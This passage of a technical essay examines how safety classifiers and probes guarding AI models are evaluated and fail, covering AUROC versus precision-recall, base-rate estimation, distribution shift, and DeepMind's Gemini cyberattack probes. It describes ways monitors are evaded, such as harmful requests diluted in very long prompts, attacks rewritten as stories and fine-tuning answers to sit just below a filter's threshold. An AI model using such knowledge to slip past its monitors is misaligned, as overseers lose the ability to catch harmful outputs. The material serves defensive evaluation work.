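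If 90% of real traffic is this easy, 0.969 is the correct AUROC for that traffic, but it overstates how well the classifier will perform at a strict threshold. If the harmful, easy and hard scores follow bell curves of equal spread, nearly all the false alarms at an overall false positive rate of 1% come from the hard items, so the pipeline can flag 10% of those. Recall is then about 29%. A classifier with the same AUROC and only one kind of harmless text would have a recall of 62% at the same false positive rate.

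### The dispute over precision-recall curves

Many researchers recommend replacing the ROC curve with a precision-recall curve when harm is rare. This curve plots precision against recall at every threshold, so it shows the false alarms that a low base rate produces. The area under it is 1 for a perfect classifier and about equal to the base rate for random scores, or about 0.001 on the assistant's traffic.

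Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015), in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*, illustrated the difference with a simulated classifier. At one threshold, it caught 500 of 1,000 positives and wrongly flagged 16% of the negatives. Increasing the number of negatives from 1,000 to 10,000 leaves the ROC curve unchanged, but raises false alarms from 160 to 1,600 and lowers precision from 76% to 24%.

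They also retested tools that search for the genes of microRNAs, a kind of small RNA molecule, on two datasets. In one, the negatives were real microRNAs with their letters shuffled. In the other, the negatives were other candidate sequences from a worm's genome, which are harder to tell apart from real microRNAs.

| Tool | AUROC, shuffled negatives | AUROC, genome negatives | Precision-recall area, shuffled | Precision-recall area, genome |
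|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiRFinder | 0.992 | 0.772 | 0.945 | 0.106 |
| RNAmicro | 0.858 | 0.886 | 0.559 | 0.054 |

MiRFinder's AUROC fell sharply, so its ranking was worse on the genome data. RNAmicro's AUROC rose slightly, but its precision-recall area fell to a tenth of its previous value, probably because positives were about nine times rarer relative to negatives in the genome data. A fall in the precision-recall area can therefore come from harder negatives, a lower base rate or both, and the area alone isn't enough to tell which.

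McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, reject the claim that the precision-recall area is generally the better measure for rare classes. They found the claim in 424 papers, 167 of which gave no source for it. Their argument starts from two formulas, in which both averages run over the harmful items and use each item's score as the threshold:

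AUROC = 1 − average of (false positive rate)

precision-recall area = 1 − (1 − h) × average of (false positive rate / share of all items flagged)

The second formula amounts to the average precision at the scores of the harmful items. Dividing by the share of items flagged gives mistakes among the highest scores more weight, because few items are flagged there. Take six texts, ranked from the highest score to the lowest: harmless, harmful, harmful, harmless, harmful, harmless. Swapping the top two corrects one mistake, and swapping the fourth and fifth corrects another:

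| | AUROC | Precision-recall area |
|---|---|---|
| Original order | 0.556 | 0.589 |
| After swapping the top two | 0.667 | 0.756 |
| After swapping the fourth and fifth | 0.667 | 0.639 |

Both corrections raise AUROC by the same amount, but the one at the top raises the precision-recall area more than three times as much as the other. McDermott and colleagues conclude that the choice between the two measures should depend on which mistakes matter, not on how rare the positives are. They prefer AUROC when nobody knows yet how a team will use the classifier, or when misses are especially harmful. They prefer the precision-recall area when false positives are harmful and fairness between groups is not a concern.

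The fairness condition exists because the area under the precision-recall curve can favour groups with higher base rates. In a simulation with base rates of 5% and 1%, choosing models by this area improved the ranking within the 5% group. In the more realistic version of the simulation, it also worsened the ranking within the 1% group. On real datasets the effect was mild and sometimes absent. For a safety classifier the groups might be languages, and a team could then raise its score by neglecting a language with few harmful requests.

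Rarity matters somewhat more than this argument implies, because it affects which mistakes matter. If a miss is as bad as 100 false alarms, the pipeline should flag an item when its odds of harm exceed 0.01. At a base rate of 50%, it should let an item through only if the score is strong evidence that the item is harmless. At a base rate of 0.1%, it should flag an item only if the score raises the odds of harm about tenfold. If costs stay the same as harm becomes rarer, the best threshold moves towards the highest scores, which the area under the precision-recall curve weights most heavily.

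Richardson, Trevizani and colleagues (2024), in *The receiver operating characteristic curve accurately assesses imbalanced datasets*, defend the ROC curve on different grounds. Anyone who knows the base rate can calculate precision from a point on the curve. In their simulation, one point corresponded to a precision of 0.87 with nine negatives per positive and 0.39 with 99 negatives per positive. They also tried subtraction and division to remove the effect of the base rate from the area under the precision-recall curve, but neither worked because the size of the effect depends on the classifier. Precision-recall areas are therefore not comparable between test sets with different shares of harmful items.

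Much of the disagreement disappears when the precision-recall curve and the area under it are judged separately. Saito and Rehmsmeier are right that the curve makes false alarms easy to see, provided the team draws it for the base rate of its own traffic. A curve from a balanced test set would make the assistant's classifier look almost perfect. The area is less useful because it combines the classifier's ranking, the base rate and many thresholds the team will never use. A team that has to act on the flags will learn more from recall and the false positive rate at its chosen threshold, along with precision calculated for several plausible base rates.

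### Estimating the base rate

That calculation needs a base rate, and published ones are scarce. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations* estimates that 0.01% of messages, and 0.07% of users active in a given week, show possible signs of psychosis or mania. These rates differ sevenfold, so a base rate has to specify what it counts. OpenAI cautions that such conversations are hard to detect and measure because they are so rare. A detector with a false positive rate of 0.01% would flag 0.01% of messages even if none of them showed signs of psychosis or mania.

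The most direct way to estimate the base rate is to label a random sample of all traffic. If 10 of 10,000 requests turn out to be harmful, the estimate is 0.1%, with a 95% interval from about 0.05% to 0.18%. Across that interval, precision for the assistant's classifier could be anywhere from 4% to 14%. Getting within about 20% of the true base rate takes around 100 harmful requests, or 100,000 labels. Small labelling errors can also inflate the estimate. If the labellers wrongly mark 0.5% of harmless requests as harmful, the sample of 10,000 will show about 60 harmful requests instead of 10.

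Labelling only flagged items is far cheaper, but it can't supply the base rate. If people read all 10,890 of the assistant's flags, they will find 900 harmful requests. That fixes the precision and shows that the base rate is at least 0.09%. The rest depends on recall:

base rate = harmful flags / (recall × all requests)

If harmful flagged items make up 0.09% of traffic, the base rate is 0.1% at 90% recall but 0.9% at 10% recall. We can't tell from the flagged items which recall is right, and recall measured on a collection of known attacks may not apply to live ones. If attackers learned to evade the classifier, it would flag fewer harmful items, and harm would seem to be getting rarer.

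It is also possible to estimate the base rate without labelling any traffic, from the share of requests that the classifier flags:

base rate = (share flagged − false positive rate) / (recall − false positive rate)

For the assistant, this gives (0.01089 − 0.01) / 0.89 = 0.1%, which is correct. If the team thought the false positive rate was 0.9% instead of 1%, it would get 0.21%, and at 1.1% the estimate would be negative. When nearly all flags are false alarms, a small error in the false positive rate can be as large as the share of requests that are harmful.

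A team with limited labelling time can do better by sampling flagged and unflagged requests separately and weighting each group by its size. Suppose the team labels 1,000 random flags and finds 83 harmful, which implies between about 700 and 1,100 harmful requests among all the flags. It also labels 3,000 random unflagged requests and finds none harmful, which by the rule of three allows up to about 990 more. The base rate is then roughly between 0.07% and 0.21%. These 4,000 labels give an estimate about as precise as the one from 10,000 random requests. Most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the unflagged requests, so the team should label more of those if it can, particularly ones that scored just below the threshold.

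## Distribution shift after validation

An estimate of the base rate, like any other test result, describes the data the team had at the time. Distribution shift is a difference between the data a team tested a classifier on and the data the classifier meets in use. Four kinds of change can cause it:

- a new share of harmful items, as when a wave of attacks triples the number of harmful requests
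- new kinds of text, as when users start pasting in whole codebases
- a new definition of harm, as when a company decides to allow questions about lock-picking
- a new underlying model, as when the developer releases an update

If only the share of harmful items changes, AUROC, recall and the false positive rate stay the same. Each of the other changes can alter recall and the false positive rate at a fixed threshold without altering AUROC.

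### More harm of the same kind

If the assistant's harmful requests rise from 1,000 to 3,000 a day but look the same as before, its classifier still catches 90% of them and still flags 1% of harmless requests. Precision rises from 8.3% to 21.3%. Calibrated scores become too low, but the correction is simple if the team knows both base rates:

new odds of harm = old odds × (new base-rate odds / old base-rate odds)

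The base-rate odds have tripled, so a score of 0.5 (odds of 1 to 1) should now be about 0.75 (odds of 3 to 1).

Correcting for the new mix can raise precision but leave many requests unanswered. *Available Guardrails* (2026) tested classifiers that may decline to answer, using a dataset in which some requests are out of scope. When out-of-scope requests made up 30% of the traffic, the old decision rule's precision was 0.753. Exact reweighting raised it to 0.935, but the classifier then answered only 45.5% of requests.

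### New text at the same AUROC

Suppose 94% of harmless prompts score below 0.6, the other 6% score above it, and every attack of a new kind scores exactly 0.6. The attacks outrank 94% of harmless prompts, so AUROC is 0.94. But a threshold that flags 5% of harmless prompts has to be above 0.6, so it catches none of the attacks.

Tehabsim and colleagues found a very similar result with the detector MTK. When it monitored Llama 2, it had an AUROC of 0.942 on one family of jailbreaks, but it caught only 11.4% of the attacks at a false positive rate of 5.4%. At a false positive rate of 7.6%, it caught all of them. Each attack consisted of a template followed by a suffix. In a larger set of 850 such prompts, removing the suffix raised recall from 11.2% to 93.5%, although the harmful requests were the same.

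### A new definition of harm

In a dataset from *Case as Judge* (2026), a study of content moderation, a policy change alters the labels of 10,000 of 50,000 posts. A hypothetical example with 1,000 posts shows what a change of that size can do. A classifier gives 100 dangerous posts a score of 0.9, 200 borderline posts 0.6 and 700 harmless posts 0.1, and the pipeline flags everything above 0.5. Under a strict policy that counts the borderline posts as harmful, the pipeline makes no mistakes. If the company loosens the policy, those 200 posts become false alarms, and the false positive rate rises from 0% to 200 / 900, or 22%, while AUROC stays at 1.

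A threshold of 0.7 would fix this example, but real classifiers don't rank borderline text so neatly. *FlexGuard* (2026) set a separate threshold for each of three policies, and Qwen3Guard's F1 on prompts was still 19.2% lower under the loose policy than under the strict one. Some of that drop may occur simply because fewer items count as harmful under a looser policy. If the share of harmful items falls from 50% to 20%, while recall stays at 90% and the false positive rate at 5%, F1 falls from 0.92 to 0.86.

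A company may not notice its reviewers gradually becoming stricter, as it would a policy rewrite, because the texts and the scores stay the same. *Available Guardrails* points out that reweighting can't help here and that fixing the problem requires fresh labels. Monitoring was also slow, detecting a shift of 2.5% within 2,000 checks only 11.3% of the time.

### A new underlying model

An update to the underlying model can shift all of a probe's scores by the same amount, which leaves AUROC unchanged. Suppose the scores for harmless inputs follow a bell curve and the threshold flags 1% of them. A rise of 1.3 standard deviations would then raise the false positive rate to about 15%, the worst case that Shire and Kim measured.

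A fall of the same size is harder to notice. If harmful scores follow a bell curve of equal spread and the probe starts with 90% recall, recall drops to about 50%, while the false positive rate drops to 0.015%. A team that watches only complaints about wrongful blocks would see this as an improvement. In Shire and Kim's 18 main comparisons, the false positive rate at least doubled in ten and fell by at least half in one.

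How much a model update degrades a probe depends on the type of update. Duan found that quantization, which stores a model's numbers at lower precision, reduced a probe's AUROC by 0.05 or more in at most 3.3% of cases, while fine-tuning did so in 43% to 54%. For probes that detect harmful prompts, AUROC fell by a median of only 0.024 across all the updates, but recall at a 1% false positive rate fell by a median of ten percentage points.

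Rankings can also hold after a larger change. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) reports that probes kept similar accuracy when researchers moved them from a base model to versions trained to imitate a reasoning model. It still advises resetting the threshold for each new dataset, and finds that the probes failed mainly on harmless prompts that sound harmful.

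### Google DeepMind's probes for Gemini

The most detailed public account of new kinds of text defeating a probe comes from Google DeepMind. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, trained probes to detect requests to Gemini 2.5 Flash for help with cyberattacks. They deliberately left long prompts out of the training data, because training on them is expensive, and then tested the probes on long prompts anyway. The three sets of data were different by design:

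- The training set had 3,175 examples: 1,928 short attacks, 1,206 ordinary short requests and 41 attacks spread over several turns of conversation. (The paper also lists harmless security questions as training data, but doesn't count them separately.)
- The validation set, which they used to choose the threshold, had short attacks and ordinary short requests unrelated to coding.
- The test set had nine kinds of data. Its ordinary short requests were about coding, and its long prompts surrounded a request with software code, with an average length of more than 900,000 tokens for the harmless ones.

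They chose the threshold that minimised a weighted average of the error rates:

weighted error = sum of (weight × error rate) / sum of weights

The weight was 50 for false positives on ordinary requests, 5 for missed attacks, and 2 for false positives on hard negatives, such as a question about how a past data breach happened. The reasoning was that real attacks are very rare, so the probe should almost never flag an ordinary request but can occasionally flag a security question.

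Since the validation set had only two kinds of data, the rule for choosing the threshold comes down to

(50 × false positive rate on ordinary short requests + 5 × miss rate on short attacks) / 55

A one-point increase in the false positive rate is worth accepting only if it lowers the miss rate by more than ten percentage points. On traffic like the assistant's, where 0.1% of requests are harmful, this equates one miss with 100 false alarms. That seems reasonable, but the rule doesn't account for long prompts.

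The table gives the error rates on the test set for four probes and for Gemini 2.5 Flash prompted to act as a classifier:

| Kind of data | Mean-pooled linear | Attention | Linear with moving average | Attention in rolling windows | Prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Harmless texts flagged** | | | | | |
| Ordinary short requests | 1.05% | 0.3% | 1.01% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Ordinary long requests | 0.5% | 0.0% | 13.55% | 1.23% | 0.7% |
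| Short security questions | 11.41% | 10.07% | 16.78% | 6.71% | 14.09% |
| Multi-turn security conversations | 8.20% | 3.28% | 75.41% | 11.48% | 19.67% |
| **Attacks missed** | | | | | |
| Short attacks | 13.69% | 9.98% | 11.37% | 8.58% | 8.58% |
| Long attacks | 99.13% | 87.88% | 1.73% | 3.03% | 6.06% |
| Multi-turn attacks | 63.32% | 35.91% | 5.41% | 26.25% | 13.51% |
| Known jailbreaks | 70.48% | 2.40% | 2.95% | 2.41% | 8.74% |
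| Attacks rewritten as stories | 47.56% | 43.39% | 14.15% | 42.46% | 20.65% |
| **Weighted test error** | 6.18% | 3.53% | 8.63% | 2.64% | 2.04% |

The mean-pooled linear probe missed 13.69% of short attacks and 99.13% of long ones. The percentages fit a set of 231 long attacks, of which the probe caught two. Yet its weighted test error was only 6.18%. Applying the stated weights to the rates in the table gives about 12%, so the study must have combined them somewhat differently. Readers could not tell from either figure that the probe missed nearly all long attacks. Under the stated weights, missing every long attack adds only 5/129, or 3.9 percentage points, to the error.

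When Kramár and colleagues gave missed attacks a weight of 1 instead of 5, the weighted test error obscured the failure even more. It was 1.63%, although the same type of probe missed every long attack and 93% of multi-turn ones.

AUROC on familiar data wouldn't have revealed the problem either. On public datasets where the training and test texts came from the same source, an attention probe had a median AUROC of 0.983, the highest of any design, but the attention probe for Gemini missed 88% of long attacks.

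### What the new designs repaired

A mean-pooled probe scores each token and averages the scores. Suppose the 100 tokens of a harmful request score 5 each, all other tokens score −1, and the pipeline flags averages above 0. With 100 other tokens, the average is 2 and the pipeline flags the prompt. If the same request is in a prompt of 900,000 tokens, the average falls to −0.999 and the pipeline misses it. An attention probe takes a weighted average, so a huge number of slightly relevant tokens can still outweigh a few very relevant ones.

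Taking the highest token score instead of the average solves this problem but makes false alarms more likely as prompts get longer. If each harmless token independently has a one-in-a-million chance of scoring above the threshold, the chance of a false alarm is 0.1% for a harmless prompt of 1,000 tokens and 59% for one of 900,000. Kramár and colleagues trained one probe with attention and then ran it with maximum scores. It caught every long attack but also flagged 44% of ordinary long requests.

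The preferred probe takes an attention-weighted average within each window of ten tokens, then uses the highest average. Averaging makes one stray token less likely to cause an alarm, and using the highest average prevents distant text from diluting a harmful passage. The probe missed 3.03% of long attacks and flagged 1.23% of ordinary long requests, although its training data contained no long prompts.

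It still missed about a quarter of multi-turn attacks and 42% of attacks rewritten as stories. Training an attention probe directly on long prompts had a similarly narrow effect. It reduced misses on long attacks to 1.34%, at 22 times the training cost, but the probe still missed 29% of multi-turn attacks and 36% of attacks rewritten as stories. Prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash missed fewer of both but flagged more of the harmless multi-turn conversations. The false-alarm comparison is weak because the percentages fit a set of only 61 conversations, which would mean 12 false alarms for Gemini and 7 for the probe.

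In a combined system, the probe decided the clear cases and passed the uncertain 8% to Gemini 2.5 Flash. This gave a slightly lower weighted error than either model alone, but the error bars were wide. None of these designs did much to stop attackers who adjust their prompts, who can generally defeat a classifier more often than a fixed test set suggests.

### The same answer in another style

Text can also change in ways that have nothing to do with harm. Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025), in *Know Thy Judge*, took 100 model answers, half of them harmful, and had a language model rewrite them as bullet points, as news reports and as stories. A person then labelled the new versions without access to the old labels, and agreed with them at least 99% of the time. The safety judges were less consistent. The table compares the original answers with the stories:

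| Judge | Harmful answers missed: original | As stories | Harmless answers flagged: original | As stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 12% | 36% | 22% | 14% |
| ShieldGemma | 50% | 70% | 10% | 4% |
| WildGuard | 2% | 12% | 12% | 6% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 4% | 2% | 12% | 18% |

The HarmBench classifier's miss rate rose by 0.24, from 6 of the 50 harmful answers to 18. WildGuard's misses rose from one to six, which could more easily be chance. Bullet points slightly improved the accuracy of all four judges.

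For three of the judges, the stories led to more misses and fewer false alarms. This would happen if their scores generally fell, in which case lowering the threshold would recover some of the misses. Eiras and colleagues report only verdicts, not scores, so we can't tell from their results whether the scores fell.

Distribution shift can affect output guards that have no access to the main model's activations. If a developer updates the main model and its answers become chattier, the guard receives a new kind of text, even though the guard and the users' requests haven't changed.

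### When the filter changes the model

A pipeline can also cause its own distribution shift. Developers often fine-tune a model so that the filter blocks fewer of its answers. Ball and Haupt (2025) argue in *Don't Walk the Line* that this tends to push answers towards the filter's decision boundary, where mistakes are most common. The likely reason is that an answer only needs to score just below the threshold to get through. They didn't measure where the scores ended up, so they haven't shown that this happens.

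Even without such drift, the training would lower the filter's recall. Suppose a model gives 1,000 harmful answers a day, and the filter catches 900. Fine-tuning then removes 800 of the answers the filter caught and none of those it missed. The filter now catches 100 of the remaining 200, so its recall has fallen from 90% to 50%, but users still receive 100 harmful answers a day. If some of the 800 instead become harmful answers that the filter misses, users receive more than 100, and no one can tell from the filter's flags alone which has happened.

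Ball and Haupt use a simple model to explain why borderline answers are costly. Let *t* be the probability that an answer is unsafe, *u* its value to the user, and *λ* the cost of blocking a safe answer, with the harm from showing an unsafe one set to 1:

value if shown = u − t

value if blocked = −λ × (1 − t)

With *u* and *λ* both 1 and a threshold of 0.5, the values are:

| Probability that the answer is unsafe | 0.05 | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.95 |
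|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pipeline's action | show | show | block | block |
| Value | 0.95 | 0.51 | −0.49 | −0.05 |

The value is lowest just above the threshold. But in this example, an answer just below it is still worth more than any blocked answer, which supports making answers safer rather than making them extreme in either direction.

Their experiments also suggest this. They trained four models with a reward for helpful answers that the guard scored far from 0.5. Harmfulness fell in all four, from 0.19 to 0.04 on a scale of 0 to 3 for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, for example, and helpfulness hardly changed in the three larger models. However, they compared the trained models with the original models, not with models trained simply to avoid the guard, so the results don't isolate the benefit of avoiding scores near 0.5. In another version, they rewarded unsafe answers to unsafe prompts,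 which should have been easier for the guard to catch. Helpfulness fell in all four models and harmfulness rose in three.

Retraining the classifier on its own traffic can create a second feedback loop. If reviewers label only the flagged requests and the team treats the rest as harmless, the assistant's 100 missed requests a day enter the training data with the wrong label. The next classifier then learns to miss requests like them.

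### Alarms that need no labels

Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, notes that labels rarely arrive in real time, which makes signals that don't require them appealing to monitor. The simplest is average confidence, where confidence is the probability the classifier gives to its own verdict. Scores of 0.99 and 0.01 both mean a confidence of 0.99.

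Average confidence is therefore a poor alarm. If the assistant's classifier started scoring harmful requests 0.01 instead of 0.99, it would miss all of them with no change in average confidence. Even if its confidence on all 1,000 harmful requests fell from 0.99 to 0.5, the average over a million requests would fall by only 0.0005. Confidence can also stay high when errors are widespread, as it did in the simulated drift that Sahoo and colleagues studied. Noise can push a score well past the decision boundary, onto the wrong side.

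A better alarm compares the whole distribution of scores with an earlier one. Leong's alarm finds the cut-off below which the share of scores has changed most, and goes off if that change is large enough. Using the latest 100 scores, it detected 86.8% of the shifts, after about 40 requests on average. But most of the shifted streams replaced harmless prompts with mostly harmful ones. Leong also cautions that the alarm detects a change in scores, not a loss of accuracy.

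Shifts in real traffic can be far smaller. If harmful requests tripled from 0.1% to 0.3% of the assistant's traffic, the share of scores below any cut-off would change by at most 0.002. With *n* scores in the window and a much larger reference set, chance can produce a gap of about 1.36 / √n at the usual 5% level, so the team would need about 460,000 scores to detect the change. A test on that many scores would also detect harmless changes, such as fewer work questions at weekends. In Leong's tests, varied traffic raised the false alarm rate 5.4-fold unless the alarm threshold was set on representative traffic.

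The team should also count the requests that receive no valid score. With a limit of 16 output tokens, three reasoning models that Leong ran as monitors used every token on hidden reasoning and returned no valid score for any of 100 requests. Software that assigns a default score to an empty reply would hide this failure.

### Labelled checks

To find out whether the classifier still works, the team has to label some of the traffic, including requests the classifier didn't flag. Suppose the team labels 3,000 random unflagged requests every week and investigates if two or more are harmful. At the normal rate of 100 misses a day, this would lead to an investigation in about 4% of weeks. That figure would rise to about 80% if the classifier stopped catching anything, but only to 23% if recall fell from 90% to 70%.

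Random samples therefore catch a collapse but not a moderate decline. A team can detect smaller declines by regularly running a stored set of known harmful prompts through the live pipeline. Shire and Kim found that labelled prompts from each category of harm revealed failures confined to one category, which both their label-free check and an AUROC check had missed. Random samples are still necessary because they can reveal kinds of harm that nobody thought to include in the stored set.

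The team should break these results down by type of text, such as length, language, subject and number of turns. Tehabsim and colleagues recommend reporting the false positive rate on realistic traffic and the recall for each family of attacks at a strict false positive rate. For Gemini, a single row for long attacks would have shown the failure, which was not visible in the weighted error. The team should add a row for each new type of text that appears in the traffic.

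Developers should retest the classifier before release whenever it or the underlying model changes. Duan recommends retesting by default after fine-tuning. The first step, which takes minutes, is to run 1,000 stored harmless prompts through the new version and count how many score above the old threshold. With a false-positive limit of 1%, about ten should, whereas about 150 would have after the worst update in Shire and Kim's study.

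Shire and Kim also tested a check that estimates the new false positive rate from the mean and standard deviation of the stored prompts' scores. In the first phase of their study, the check flagged 91.8% of the cases in which the rate had at least doubled or halved, and cleared 89.8% of the others. A rule based on AUROC flagged 1.9% of the cases with such a change.

Resetting the threshold on stored harmless prompts brought the average false positive rate back to between 0.96 and 1.02 times its target. The stored prompts must all be harmless, because the ten highest scores out of 1,000 set the threshold for a 1% false positive limit. When Shire and Kim replaced ten of the prompts with the highest-scoring harmful ones, the threshold rose so high that the probe caught at most 1.7% of harmful prompts.

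If the ranking has deteriorated too, the team may be able to repair the probe without new labels. Duan ran the same texts through the old and new models and used the paired activations to map the new model's activations back onto the old model's. By AUROC, this repaired all 111 damaged cases. AUROC also held up when Shire and Kim tried realignment, but with one of their two methods the false positive rate at the old threshold was off by a factor of more than 1.5 in every case. A team that realigns a probe should therefore reset the threshold, then measure recall on labelled harmful prompts.
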